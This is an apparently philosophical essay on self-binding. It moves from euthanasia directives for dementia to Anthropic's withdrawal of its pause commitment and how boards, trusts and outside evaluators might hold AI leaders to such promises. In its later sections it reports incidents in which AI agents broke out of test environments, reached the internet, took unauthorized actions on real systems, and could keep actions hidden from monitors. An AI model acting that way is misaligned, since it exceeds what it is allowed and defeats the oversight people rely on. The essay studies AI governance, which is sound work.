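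A Belgian with dementia can receive euthanasia only while she is competent. Doctors therefore never have to choose between her directive and her later resistance, but she may have to die while she still enjoys her life, because she will lose the option if she waits. De Standaard's *Ook met gevorderde dementie moet euthanasie mogelijk zijn* (2025) reports a general feeling that such patients die too early, and says that the national bioethics committee wants to extend the law. De Standaard's *Wie de euthanasie arts elke beoordeling van het lijden ontneemt* (2026), an opinion article critical of a Belgian bill, says the bill would go further than the Dutch rules. The doctor would check only whether the patient's condition matched her description, and would rely on her earlier view of what counts as unbearable.

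### Three problems with a directive

Wijsbek and Nys sort the philosophical doubts about euthanasia directives into three problems, one of which, the "someone else problem", is the identity argument against Margo's directive. Like DeGrazia, they answer that the patient remains the same human being, and they add that Mrs. Cornel's directive was about that human being. The Dutch and Quebec rules rest on the same assumption. Belgium's ban doesn't rest on the opposite view, since Belgians can refuse tube feeding in advance for late-stage dementia, which would make little sense if the patient were someone else by then.

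The "response-shift problem" is that people often judge a condition differently once they are in it. Many healthy people think they could not bear life in a wheelchair, but find it quite good if they come to need one. If dementia has a similar effect, a directive may rest on a bad prediction. Wijsbek and Nys reply that people can learn a lot about dementia by watching relatives and talking to those in its early stages. Mrs. Cornel had seen what dementia did to her mother, and she suffered from it as she had expected.

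They also quote den Hartogh, who, like Cantor, objects to living with dementia even if he would be content. He says that for him, being happy with the Teletubbies, a television programme for toddlers, would be the culmination of the horror. Like Franklin-Hall, they think that a patient who can't reconsider her old values has not revised them. Den Hartogh contrasts Saul, who gave up his old values when he became the apostle Paul, with a patient whose values have only "disappeared beyond the horizon".

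This last reply shows that the patient has not changed her mind, but it doesn't show that she predicted her experience correctly. A man who expected to be miserable may be cheerful in the nursing home without having reconsidered anything. The Dutch requirement of present suffering deals with this better than any philosophical argument, because the doctor has to check how the patient feels. But it also stops a doctor from helping someone like den Hartogh, who made no mistake about his future feelings but did not want to live that way.

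The "problem of normative authority" is whether the earlier decision should prevail even if the person could foresee her condition. Wijsbek and Nys believe that a person's deeper values outlast her ability to think about them, but they don't accept Dworkin's view that these values always outweigh present pleasures. They also argue that treating someone against her will violates her autonomy, but refusing her euthanasia does not, because nobody has a right to be killed. A doctor could therefore withhold antibiotics from Margo because of her directive and still refuse to give her a lethal injection.

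In Mrs. Cornel's case, they think her earlier values and her present well-being both supported euthanasia. They are probably right about her interests, but her answers to Arends still conflicted with the directive. The Dutch rules handle such a conflict according to what the answers show about the patient's condition. Quebec lets a refusal prevail. Current Belgian law prevents the question from arising, but the Belgian bill would let the directive prevail even if the patient is now content. None of these rules establishes which self ought to have authority, and each exposes different patients to the risk of a mistake.

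### Who decides what resistance means

Rules can make the doctor's task easier by requiring the patient to write a clear statement in her own words, which according to the Dutch Code usually carries more weight than a printed form. They can also require her to name a trigger, as Mrs. Cornel did when she wrote about leaving home, and to update the document while she can. Rules can also require the doctor to seek other opinions. Under the Dutch Code, the doctor should consult two independent colleagues, one of them an expert in the patient's illness, and consider their reasons if they disagree with the doctor.

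But these colleagues see a patient who may be unable to tell them much, so they also rely on the doctor's notes and on conversations with relatives and carers. If the doctor, relatives and carers have already decided that her "no" is a symptom, a colleague may only hear that interpretation repeated. It would help if the colleague heard her exact words and saw how she behaved on different days before being told what others thought they meant.

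Critics of the 2020 ruling said it left too much to doctors. Cardinal Willem Eijk, who trained as a doctor, said it increased doctors' uncertainty, according to The Tablet (2020). Buijsen objects that the judges never discussed human rights, including the duty under European law to protect people who can't decide freely and with full understanding about ending their lives. He accepts that the judges' reading may be the best one but thinks they failed to show it.

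More detailed rules would remove some of this uncertainty, but they could not list every way a confused person might object. Mrs. Cornel's movement during the injection was weak evidence because she was heavily sedated. Her repeated answers to Arends were better evidence and deserved an explanation. A doctor who hears such answers can reasonably conclude that the patient doesn't understand the question. If the patient keeps giving them when she is calm, and seems to mean that her life is still bearable, the doctor should wait. Waiting may prolong her suffering, but the doctor can still act on the directive later.

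## Was Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment a lapse, a change of values or a correction?

In September 2023 Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, adopted a pause commitment, a published promise to stop training or releasing models if required safeguards were not in place. It withdrew most of that commitment in February 2026. Mrs. Cornel's doctor had to interpret her answers because she could not explain them. A company's leaders can explain at length why they gave up a promise, but outsiders still have to judge what kind of change has taken place.

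### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

The commitment was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes caused by AI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, and it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher ones largely open.

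Anthropic could amend the policy without consent from outside its own institutions. Under the current rule, which Anthropic describes as similar to its earlier ones, the chief executive and a designated officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting a trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list what has changed.

Anthropic used this freedom three times before 2026. In October 2024, it admitted some small breaches, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month it first applied the level 3 safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. These revisions loosened particular requirements but kept the promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

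Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that promise in its general form. The company now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. The requirement for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control has become a recommendation, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It still promises to delay in some situations involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

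| Situation | What Anthropic promises in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
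| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with such a model presses on without strong safeguards, and Anthropic has no clear lead | Nothing about delay |

Anthropic kept its level 3 protections and its procedure for staff to report breaches. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports every three to six months. If the company judges that the industry is creating a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must compare itself with those competitors in the Risk Report and describe what it has done to warn the public. If the point about competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

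By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times. In April, after questions from readers, it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

Version 3.4 also changed what counts as highly capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the pace of AI progress with the pace expected without AI's help. Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools only keep the overall pace steady while other sources of progress slow down, even if the pace would be far slower without those tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-acceleration, which it has found hard to define. But the remaining promises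 to delay apply only to highly capable models, so this change narrows them too.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and a month later began pushing for what became version 3.0. On the day it came out, he published his own reasons, stressing that he was not speaking for the company.

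He thinks the old policy did some good by making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. That goal was ambitious but turned out to be achievable. Reaching it took work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common reason to do it.

The next goals did not look achievable to Karnofsky. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years a model would cross thresholds that required protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to have that protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by making security so tight that it would slow the company almost as much. Anthropic's announcement of the new policy (2026) cites a report by the research institute RAND, which says the highest standard of security for a model is not currently possible.

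He also believes that these requirements distorted how the company assessed risk. Staff would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough, because the alternative was a pause, which he thought would be bad for Anthropic and for the world. He wanted staff to be able to report the risk as it was without triggering a pause if their conclusion was unfavorable.

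He also doesn't expect competitors to follow if Anthropic pauses. Some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, he says, and in the current political climate Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist". He accepts that pausing alone could be right one day, and has written a private document about when it would be. But he has little confidence that anyone can define those circumstances well enough to base a commitment on them.

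Karnofsky says he never thought unilateral commitments were a good idea. He says the original aim was to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he holds Anthropic responsible for that.

METR's original proposal partly supports him. In it, METR warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and suggested that companies write an escape clause into their policies. A company that used the clause would have to tell its employees, board and the state authorities that it was using it and that its work was no longer safe. In an earlier report, Karnofsky suggested wording that would let a company stop following its commitments if a competitor that ignored them was close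 to building more capable models.

Anthropic gave the same reason in February 2026, but it did not wait for the situation the clause was meant for. It wrote in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky leaned against keeping the old policy until the company needed an escape clause, though he thought doing so would not obviously have been wrong.

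METR's clause would have made a company admit the danger when it chose to continue instead of pausing. Anthropic gave up its commitment earlier, when Karnofsky didn't think the risk of catastrophe from current systems was high, so it had no such danger to admit. The rules for Risk Reports preserve part of the duty to admit danger, but a company that has already given itself permission to continue has less to explain when it does.

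### The critics and the replies they received

One critic complained that Anthropic was breaking what looked like a promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Employees answered that the Responsible Scaling Policy, unlike any vaguer assurances, was an explicit commitment to which people should hold the company. The critic reported that employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast, but exempted Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent. Another critic disagreed, pointing to Karnofsky's earlier report, which describes commitments to delay development if necessary. But the same report contains the suggested escape clause, so Karnofsky's account of his own views seems largely accurate, though this does not settle what his colleagues led other people to believe.

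Another complaint was that people had relied on the promise, some of them in choosing their careers. They expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the rule that it would not go ahead without them. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few details of who had promised what and who had acted on it. Someone who took a job because of the promise would be in a similar position to the peasants who built houses on the young Russian's land, and would have a complaint even if Anthropic was right to change course. It is reasonable to ask for details, because how serious her complaint is depends on what people at Anthropic told her, and little of that is public.

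Critics also argued that a promise binds nobody if its author can rewrite it at will. They said Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea, however clearly the policy listed the conditions for a pause. One defender replied that the text did make the conditions clear, and that whether it could be changed was a separate matter. Karnofsky denied that the company could revise the policy at any time, saying that this revision had taken a year of effort.

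The critics are right that nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the policy as the crew held Ulysses. But "binds nobody" is too strong, because delay and the loss of trust can bind too. Anthropic needed a year to change the policy, and its leaders lost some people's trust by changing it. The prospect of embarrassment seems to have led Anthropic to do the work on jailbreaks, but it did not preserve a commitment that might have stopped the company for years.

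*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. But honesty about withdrawing a commitment does not show that the commitment was a mistake, just as a smoker's admission that he won't quit does not show that quitting would be a mistake.

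### Signs of a lapse

A company has no mind, so the question is about the people who run it. If the withdrawal was a lapse, Anthropic's leaders still cared about safety as much as they did in 2023 but gave up the commitment when the sacrifice it required was near. They would probably have acted in haste and given weak reasons, and they might regret it later.

Little of this happened. Karnofsky worked on the change for a year, and both he and Anthropic published long explanations of what was wrong with the old policy. He says he is disappointed by the lack of regulation but excited about the new version. In these respects Anthropic resembles the Jack who made an appointment with his psychiatrist to cancel his contract.

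The timing is less reassuring. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. A promise to pause is easy to make while every threshold is far away, and discounting the future can make people abandon such a plan when they would soon have to carry it out. Similarly, if Jack had made his appointment after sleeping badly for several nights, he might still have good reasons, but his psychiatrist would want to examine them carefully.

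Karnofsky's complaint about distorted risk assessments is consistent with both a correction and a lapse. If the commitment was making staff less honest about danger, that was a good reason to redesign it. But it could have this effect only because people at the company badly wanted to avoid a pause. Suppose the drinker who gave his friend his car keys spends the evening arguing that he is sober. The arrangement has made him less honest about his condition, but few people would say he should get his keys back.

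Just as his friend could let someone else decide whether he was sober, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and let an outside body judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky hopes for regular outside reviews of the Risk Reports, but he thinks the practice is still too experimental to promise for most models. Version 3.0 requires a review only when a report covers highly capable models and its public version leaves out important information. The reviewers publish their opinion but can't stop the company.

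### Signs of a change of values

If Anthropic's leaders had changed their values, we would expect them to rank their aims differently and to stand by the new ranking. The two policies do rank aims differently. Under the old one, Anthropic had to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that the risk that matters is the combined risk from all developers. Karnofsky writes that companies should seek the most risk reduction they can get for a given amount of "business pain". He rejects the attitude that business needs matter almost nothing compared with safety. An employee who joined in 2023 because she thought the company had that attitude could fairly call this a change of values.

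The leaders can answer that they always wanted to make the world safer and have only changed their minds about how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company's basic strategy has not changed. It builds AI carefully so that other companies will copy its good practices, and this works better if it is in the lead. Anyone who believes this can regard the company's commercial success as a contribution to safety, so almost any decision that helps the business can seem to serve the original aim. It is therefore very hard for outsiders to tell whether a leader wants to be ahead for the sake of safety or has come to want the lead for its own sake.

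Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Competition can explain why a pause is infeasible. He thinks it is undesirable partly because of the benefits of AI, which would count against a pause even if every competitor agreed to one. But he says he *continues* to think this. If so, he may already have held this value in 2023 without readers of the policy noticing.

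Money could also have changed the leaders' values, which would make the change a corruption. One critic complained that hardly anyone in the discussion mentioned that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to become extremely rich when Anthropic sold shares to the public. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion that day. We can apply the test suggested for the idealist by asking whether the prospect of such wealth would have made a pause commitment less attractive even if the commitment was a good one. It surely would have. That is a reason to give less weight to the leaders' judgment about pausing, but it does not show that the judgment was wrong or that money produced it.

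Some evidence points the other way. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the withdrawn commitment among his reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied with his own list, which included delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions probably cost Anthropic money, but much less than a pause of several years would have. Its decision in November 2026 to delay its next model is also weak evidence, because Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news.

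### Signs of a correction

A correction requires better evidence or understanding that the people who wrote the 2023 policy would have accepted as a reason to change it. Ideally, they would have said in advance what would count. Some of what Anthropic learned meets this standard. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and had planned to use the results to persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

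Governments also moved more slowly than the company had hoped. One defender, who had earlier written in favour of such policies, said he had always been clear that they would succeed only if they led to regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely. He therefore came close to naming in advance what would count as evidence against them.

Critics dispute how bad the political news was. One pointed out that the European Union's code of practice already requires developers to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, and that laws in California and New York require them to follow a published safety framework. Anthropic itself counts rules of this kind among the successes of its policy. Karnofsky replies in effect that none of this comes close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. The European rule seems to require a pause in some cases, but each developer uses its own framework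 to decide what is acceptable, so a weaker framework could weaken the rule.

The main reasons a pause came to look unacceptable had been foreseen. Anthropic says that in 2023 it already expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. METR had foreseen that competitors might rush ahead, and several critics thought it obvious from the start that commercial pressure would test the commitment. When people bind themselves against a pressure they foresee, later feeling that pressure does not by itself show that they were wrong to do so, just as Ulysses's desire to go to the Sirens did not show that he was wrong to have himself tied to the mast.

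What Anthropic learned supports a smaller change than the one it made. If tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company could lower the threshold or give the decision to someone else. Karnofsky's better argument for the Roadmap is that people work harder towards goals they can reach. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) already offers some support for this, recording that in October 2026 the company completed a goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months early. But it had chosen that goal partly because it expected to reach it. The old requirements were based on what would make a model safe, and meeting an achievable goal does not show that the model is safe.

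The answer also depends on whose mind changed. Karnofsky accepts the reasons for version 3.0, but he never wanted a unilateral commitment, so for him the revision corrected a badly worded document. A colleague who told outsiders that the policy would bind the company may have been persuaded by the evidence, or may have come to care more about keeping up with competitors. Karnofsky notes that people who understood the old policy differently give different accounts of what changed. Anthropic officially gives the political climate as one of its main reasons, whereas Karnofsky thinks that had been clear for some time and says the revision was mainly about flaws in the policy's design.

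The evidence for a simple lapse is the weakest, because Anthropic's leaders took their time and still defend what they did. A correction explains the changes to testing and reporting fairly well, but it does not fully explain why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause. That decision may reflect a change of values, or some of the leaders may never have held the values that others read into the policy.

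Anthropic's future conduct could provide better evidence. If competitors were the real obstacle, Anthropic should be willing to accept a firm commitment again once its competitors are bound by one too. In his essay, Amodei proposes laws that would limit how fast any developer may let AI improve itself, as one would expect if he means what he says about competition. If such laws had a real chance of passing and Anthropic worked to weaken them, it would be much harder to believe that competition was the reason.

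## Which case does an AI developer's future leadership resemble?

Anthropic's leaders withdrew most of their promise before it forced them to stop. Any developer that makes such a promise today leaves its future leaders to decide whether to keep it when stopping is expensive. Suppose a developer promises to stop training any model that can break out of its test environment until the company has safeguards that contain it. In 2029 a model breaks out, the safeguards fail, and the chief executive asks the board to cancel the promise. The board's answer should depend partly on what has happened to the company's leadership in the meantime.

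The chief executive may still have the aims she had when she made the promise, but rivalry, money or haste may have distorted her judgment. She may sincerely have come to care more about speed, or about her country's lead over another, than about the danger. She may care about the same things as before but have learned something that makes the promise look mistaken. Or the chief executive may be a successor who never promised anything. More than one of these can be true at once, and almost any chief executive in this position will say that she is better informed.

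### Judgment bent by rivalry, money or haste

People who run AI companies have described the pressure themselves. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", Quartz reports. That October, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that American companies must publish before they first sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company to be telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

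Under such pressure, a chief executive can still care about safety but judge it badly. She may call an unclear test result a pass, though she would call it a failure if a rival reported it. If so, she has lost her reason on this one question. The promise can have authority over her under Franklin-Hall's condition, because she still holds the values behind it. The board can treat her somewhat as the psychiatrist treats Anna.

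Ulysses's crew only had to row until the song was out of earshot. Haste may pass in the same way once a launch date has gone by, but rivalry may last as long as the company has competitors. If it does, the chief executive is like Anna with a mania that never ends, and a pause that lasts until she is calm might be permanent. The promise should therefore end when tests show that the safeguards work, whether or not the pressure on her has eased.

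Unlike the Sirens' song, rivalry can also be a good reason for a decision. Whether a careful company should stop depends partly on whether a reckless competitor is two months behind. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He may have been describing a pressure that distorts judgment, a fact that sound judgment has to consider, or both. A board could ask the chief executive whether she would accept the same argument if the competitor made it. If she wouldn't, the board has grounds to distrust the argument.

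### Leaders who have come to value speed

Suppose the chief executive reads the test correctly and judges the model to be as dangerous as she would have when she made the promise. But after three years of talking to officials who fear that a hostile state will build such models first, she now thinks her country's lead is worth a risk she once refused to take. Or she has changed her mind after meeting patients whom a faster system might cure. She can explain her reasons, and she would give the same ones after a month's rest.

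Mowshowitz comes close to this description when he says that Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But the filing is weak evidence of a change of values, since companies write such documents for investors. Anthropic also warns in the filing, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurts shareholders in the near term.

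Unlike Margo, who could not review the ideal behind her directive, the chief executive can review hers and has done so, which makes her change a revision under Franklin-Hall's Revision Model. If the board's only argument is that she once wanted to be bound, the board is in the same position as the idealist's lawyer.

On this view, the more completely money corrupts the chief executive, the less her promise binds her. The promise still binds her if money has only made her misjudge the danger by her own standards, but not if it has changed her values so much that she no longer minds the danger. That can't be the right way to settle a decision that may affect millions of people, and it suggests that the board needs an argument that doesn't depend on what she used to want.

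### Leaders who know more

According to OpenAI, several of its research projects kept improving around 2017 as they used more computing power. Because of this evidence, it sought far more computing power than it had planned for and concentrated on a few lines of research that could use it. If OpenAI had promised at its founding to stay small, this finding would have been a fair reason to ask to be released from that promise. But OpenAI also believed that expanding was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI. Its experiments could show that more computing power produced better systems, but not that OpenAI had to be the one to build them. When a chief executive says she has learned something, her board should separate what she found out from what she wants to do about it.

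In 2026, much of what developers learned made AI look more dangerous. During a security test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about building larger systems safely. After incidents with its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe misalignment, a tendency to act against a developer's intentions.

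A pause commitment doesn't stop leaders from pausing sooner, so they don't need to be released from it if they learn that a model is more dangerous than they thought. It hinders them only if they learn that the danger is smaller than they feared, or that pausing would make matters worse. A developer can allow for the possibility that the danger is smaller by promising to pause only until independent tests show that the safeguards hold.

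Pauses that do harm are harder to allow for. Bagchi requires that an exception depend on something outside the promiser's control. METR's escape clause for a reckless competitor meets that requirement, but an exception for whenever the leaders think a pause is unwise does not.

### Successors who promised nothing

A successor resembles the new captain who takes over when Ulysses dies. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic expects its business to outlive its founders and has already written rules for that time. Leadership can also change much faster. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him were then leaving the board, the same article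 says.

A successor in 2029 may be honest and well informed and may always have thought that pausing was foolish. In that case, no earlier wish of her own ties her to the promise to pause. But she accepted a post whose terms she could read, unlike a captain who has to take over in mid-voyage. The company also remains a party to its contracts when its chief executive changes. If it has contracted with someone to pause, she has to honour that contract, just as the buyer of a rented house has to honour the tenant's lease.

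These are good answers to a successor who complains that nobody asked her, but they don't show that the promise was a good one. The founders could have made a rule that the company must never pause, and she would have known about that too. Elster thought that most supposed self-binding in politics amounts to binding other people. Founders who bind their successors are doing the same, so they need a reason that doesn't depend on their own wishes.

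### What a company owes the people it puts at risk

If the earlier leaders' wishes were the only ground for binding, the board could hold the chief executive to her promise when her judgment was distorted, but it would have little justification for binding one whose values had changed or who had never made the promise. Another argument covers all three cases. If the model that broke out could kill people who never agreed to the danger, the company may not expose them to it, whoever runs the company and whatever she values. Parfit's Russian could make the same argument if the peasants had a right to the land. The company then owes the duty to people outside it, so the earlier leaders need no authority over the later ones.

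Anthropic's legal form gives it something like this duty. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But a duty to balance interests protects people less than a right does. If the peasants own the land, the Russian can't keep it merely because his income from it is large. Delaware's statute on such companies also lets only shareholders with a big enough stake sue over the balance, so most people a model might endanger could not.

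The argument has limits, because the people at risk may also be waiting for a medicine that the model would help discover, and some of them could die if it is delayed. One can reply that a company may not test a drug on unwilling people even to save others. That reply is persuasive when the danger is grave but much weaker when it is slight, because people impose small risks on one another all the time, for example by driving. The argument therefore supports capping the risk a company may impose, and pausing only when the risk exceeds the cap.

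Competitors create a more serious difficulty, which invented figures can illustrate. Suppose people face a 4% chance of catastrophe if the company stops, all of it from competitors, and a 5% chance if it continues. They have grounds to object to the extra percentage point, just as people have grounds to object when a factory poisons a river that another factory already poisons. But suppose competitors copy the company's safeguards while it is in the lead, so that the risk is 5% if it continues and 7% if it stops. Stopping would then increase the risk to the people it was meant to protect.

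Amodei's strategy is to keep Anthropic ahead so that others will copy its practices. He assumes that the company's presence at the front lowers the total risk, and an appeal to the people at risk can't show whether he is right. A chief executive whose judgment has been distorted by rivalry would trust whichever estimates let her continue, so it matters a great deal who estimates the risk.

Even if exposing people to the danger is wrong anyway, a promise records a judgment that the leaders made before they had much to lose by it, and outsiders can check the leaders' conduct against it. A promise can also give someone a claim of their own. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its founding mission. But whoever holds such a claim can drop or settle it, and the people at risk have no say in that decision.

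The Russian's wife could protect the peasants because her husband could not revoke the document without her consent. Unless a law or the company's own structure places someone in her position, the people an AI model puts at risk depend on the company's leaders choosing to stop.

### The pauses of 2026

Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic chose to stop or slow down several times in 2026. The table draws on statements by OpenAI, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reports by Gizmodo and OODA Loop, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* in The Straits Times. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the last case in September.

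| When | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic said it would not release its model Mythos to the public, and began moving staff to security work | Concern about the model's ability to attack computer systems |
| After the July incident | OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and held back some larger training runs for longer | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
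| August | OpenAI slowed the development of its model Astra | Signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
| Summer | Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments | Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and resumed it on 1 October | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet |
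| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do |

These decisions count against the view that leaders will never stop unless someone holds them to it. Anthropic withdrew its general promise in February but still paused part of its training that summer. Its decision about Mythos is better evidence, because it came months before the company disclosed any of the incidents. Anthropic also gave up some product work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved around 150 product engineers to security and related work, and product teams stopped developing new features.

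OpenAI's slowdown on Astra is less clearly an example of unbound restraint. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safety rules it first published in 2023, required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI could have rewritten those rules, as Anthropic rewrote its own, but it followed them. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman explains the company's precautions by recalling that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities outran its work on safety. This suggests that a promise may make stopping easier even if its author can rewrite it, because a leader can present the pause as what the company said it would do.

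Several of the other pauses followed incidents. A drinker who stops after denting his car has shown that he can stop, but his friend wanted the keys so that he would stop before he drove. Pause commitments are mainly for dangers whose first sign might be a catastrophe. The leaders who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra acted on a test result, which is the kind of restraint a commitment is meant to produce. But tests can miss things, as Anthropic's admission about its own checks shows.

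The pauses in training were also short. A break of two weeks, or even several, is far shorter than the years of delay that Karnofsky feared, so these cases don't show what unbound leaders would do if stopping meant losing their place in the race. The companies themselves decided when to resume. Before OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Later that month, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in a review of OpenAI earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

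### Slowing every developer at once

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments around the world cooperate on this. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators whatever others did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will not slow down alone.

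One could see this as Amodei asking to be tied to the mast on condition that every other captain is tied to his. That request makes sense if he expects rivalry to distort his judgment. Coordination might also reduce the temptation itself, whereas Ulysses could not silence the sirens. An agreement that all developers kept would remove much of the pressure that makes a pause commitment hard to keep, and the objection that people would be no safer if one company stopped would no longer apply.

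A less generous reading is that a company in the lead has proposed rules that would keep its rivals from overtaking it. Anthropic's commitment to host evaluators is some evidence against this reading, because Anthropic accepted it before its rivals had to do the same. But hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down would be, so the commitment is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up for an agreement.

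### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator is most useful when a leader's judgment is distorted but her aims are unchanged. She still wants to know whether the model is safe, and someone with less to gain can tell her. METR and Redwood found weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed or left unfixed. Evaluators would also help a leader who is in fact better informed, since she could use their report to show the board that her new evidence is sound.

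Outside reviewers may feel some of the same pressure, particularly if the company can end their access or a critical report would cost them future work. A company could reduce this pressure by letting someone else appoint them and guaranteeing their access for several years.

Evaluators are much less useful if the chief executive's values have changed, or if she is a successor who never cared about the danger. She can read an accurate report, believe it and continue anyway. Stopping her requires someone else with the power to refuse, and Anthropic and OpenAI have set up different bodies that might use such a power.

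### The trust and the nonprofit

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has belonged to a company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns only 26% of it. The table compares the main powers of the trust and the foundation, largely as Stokel-Walker describes them.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
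|---|---|---|
| Directors it can appoint and remove | Four of Anthropic's seven | All of OpenAI's |
| Power over a model's release | None of its own | Its safety committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds |
| Ties to the people it oversees | The founders helped choose the first trustees | Many of its directors also sit on the company's board |

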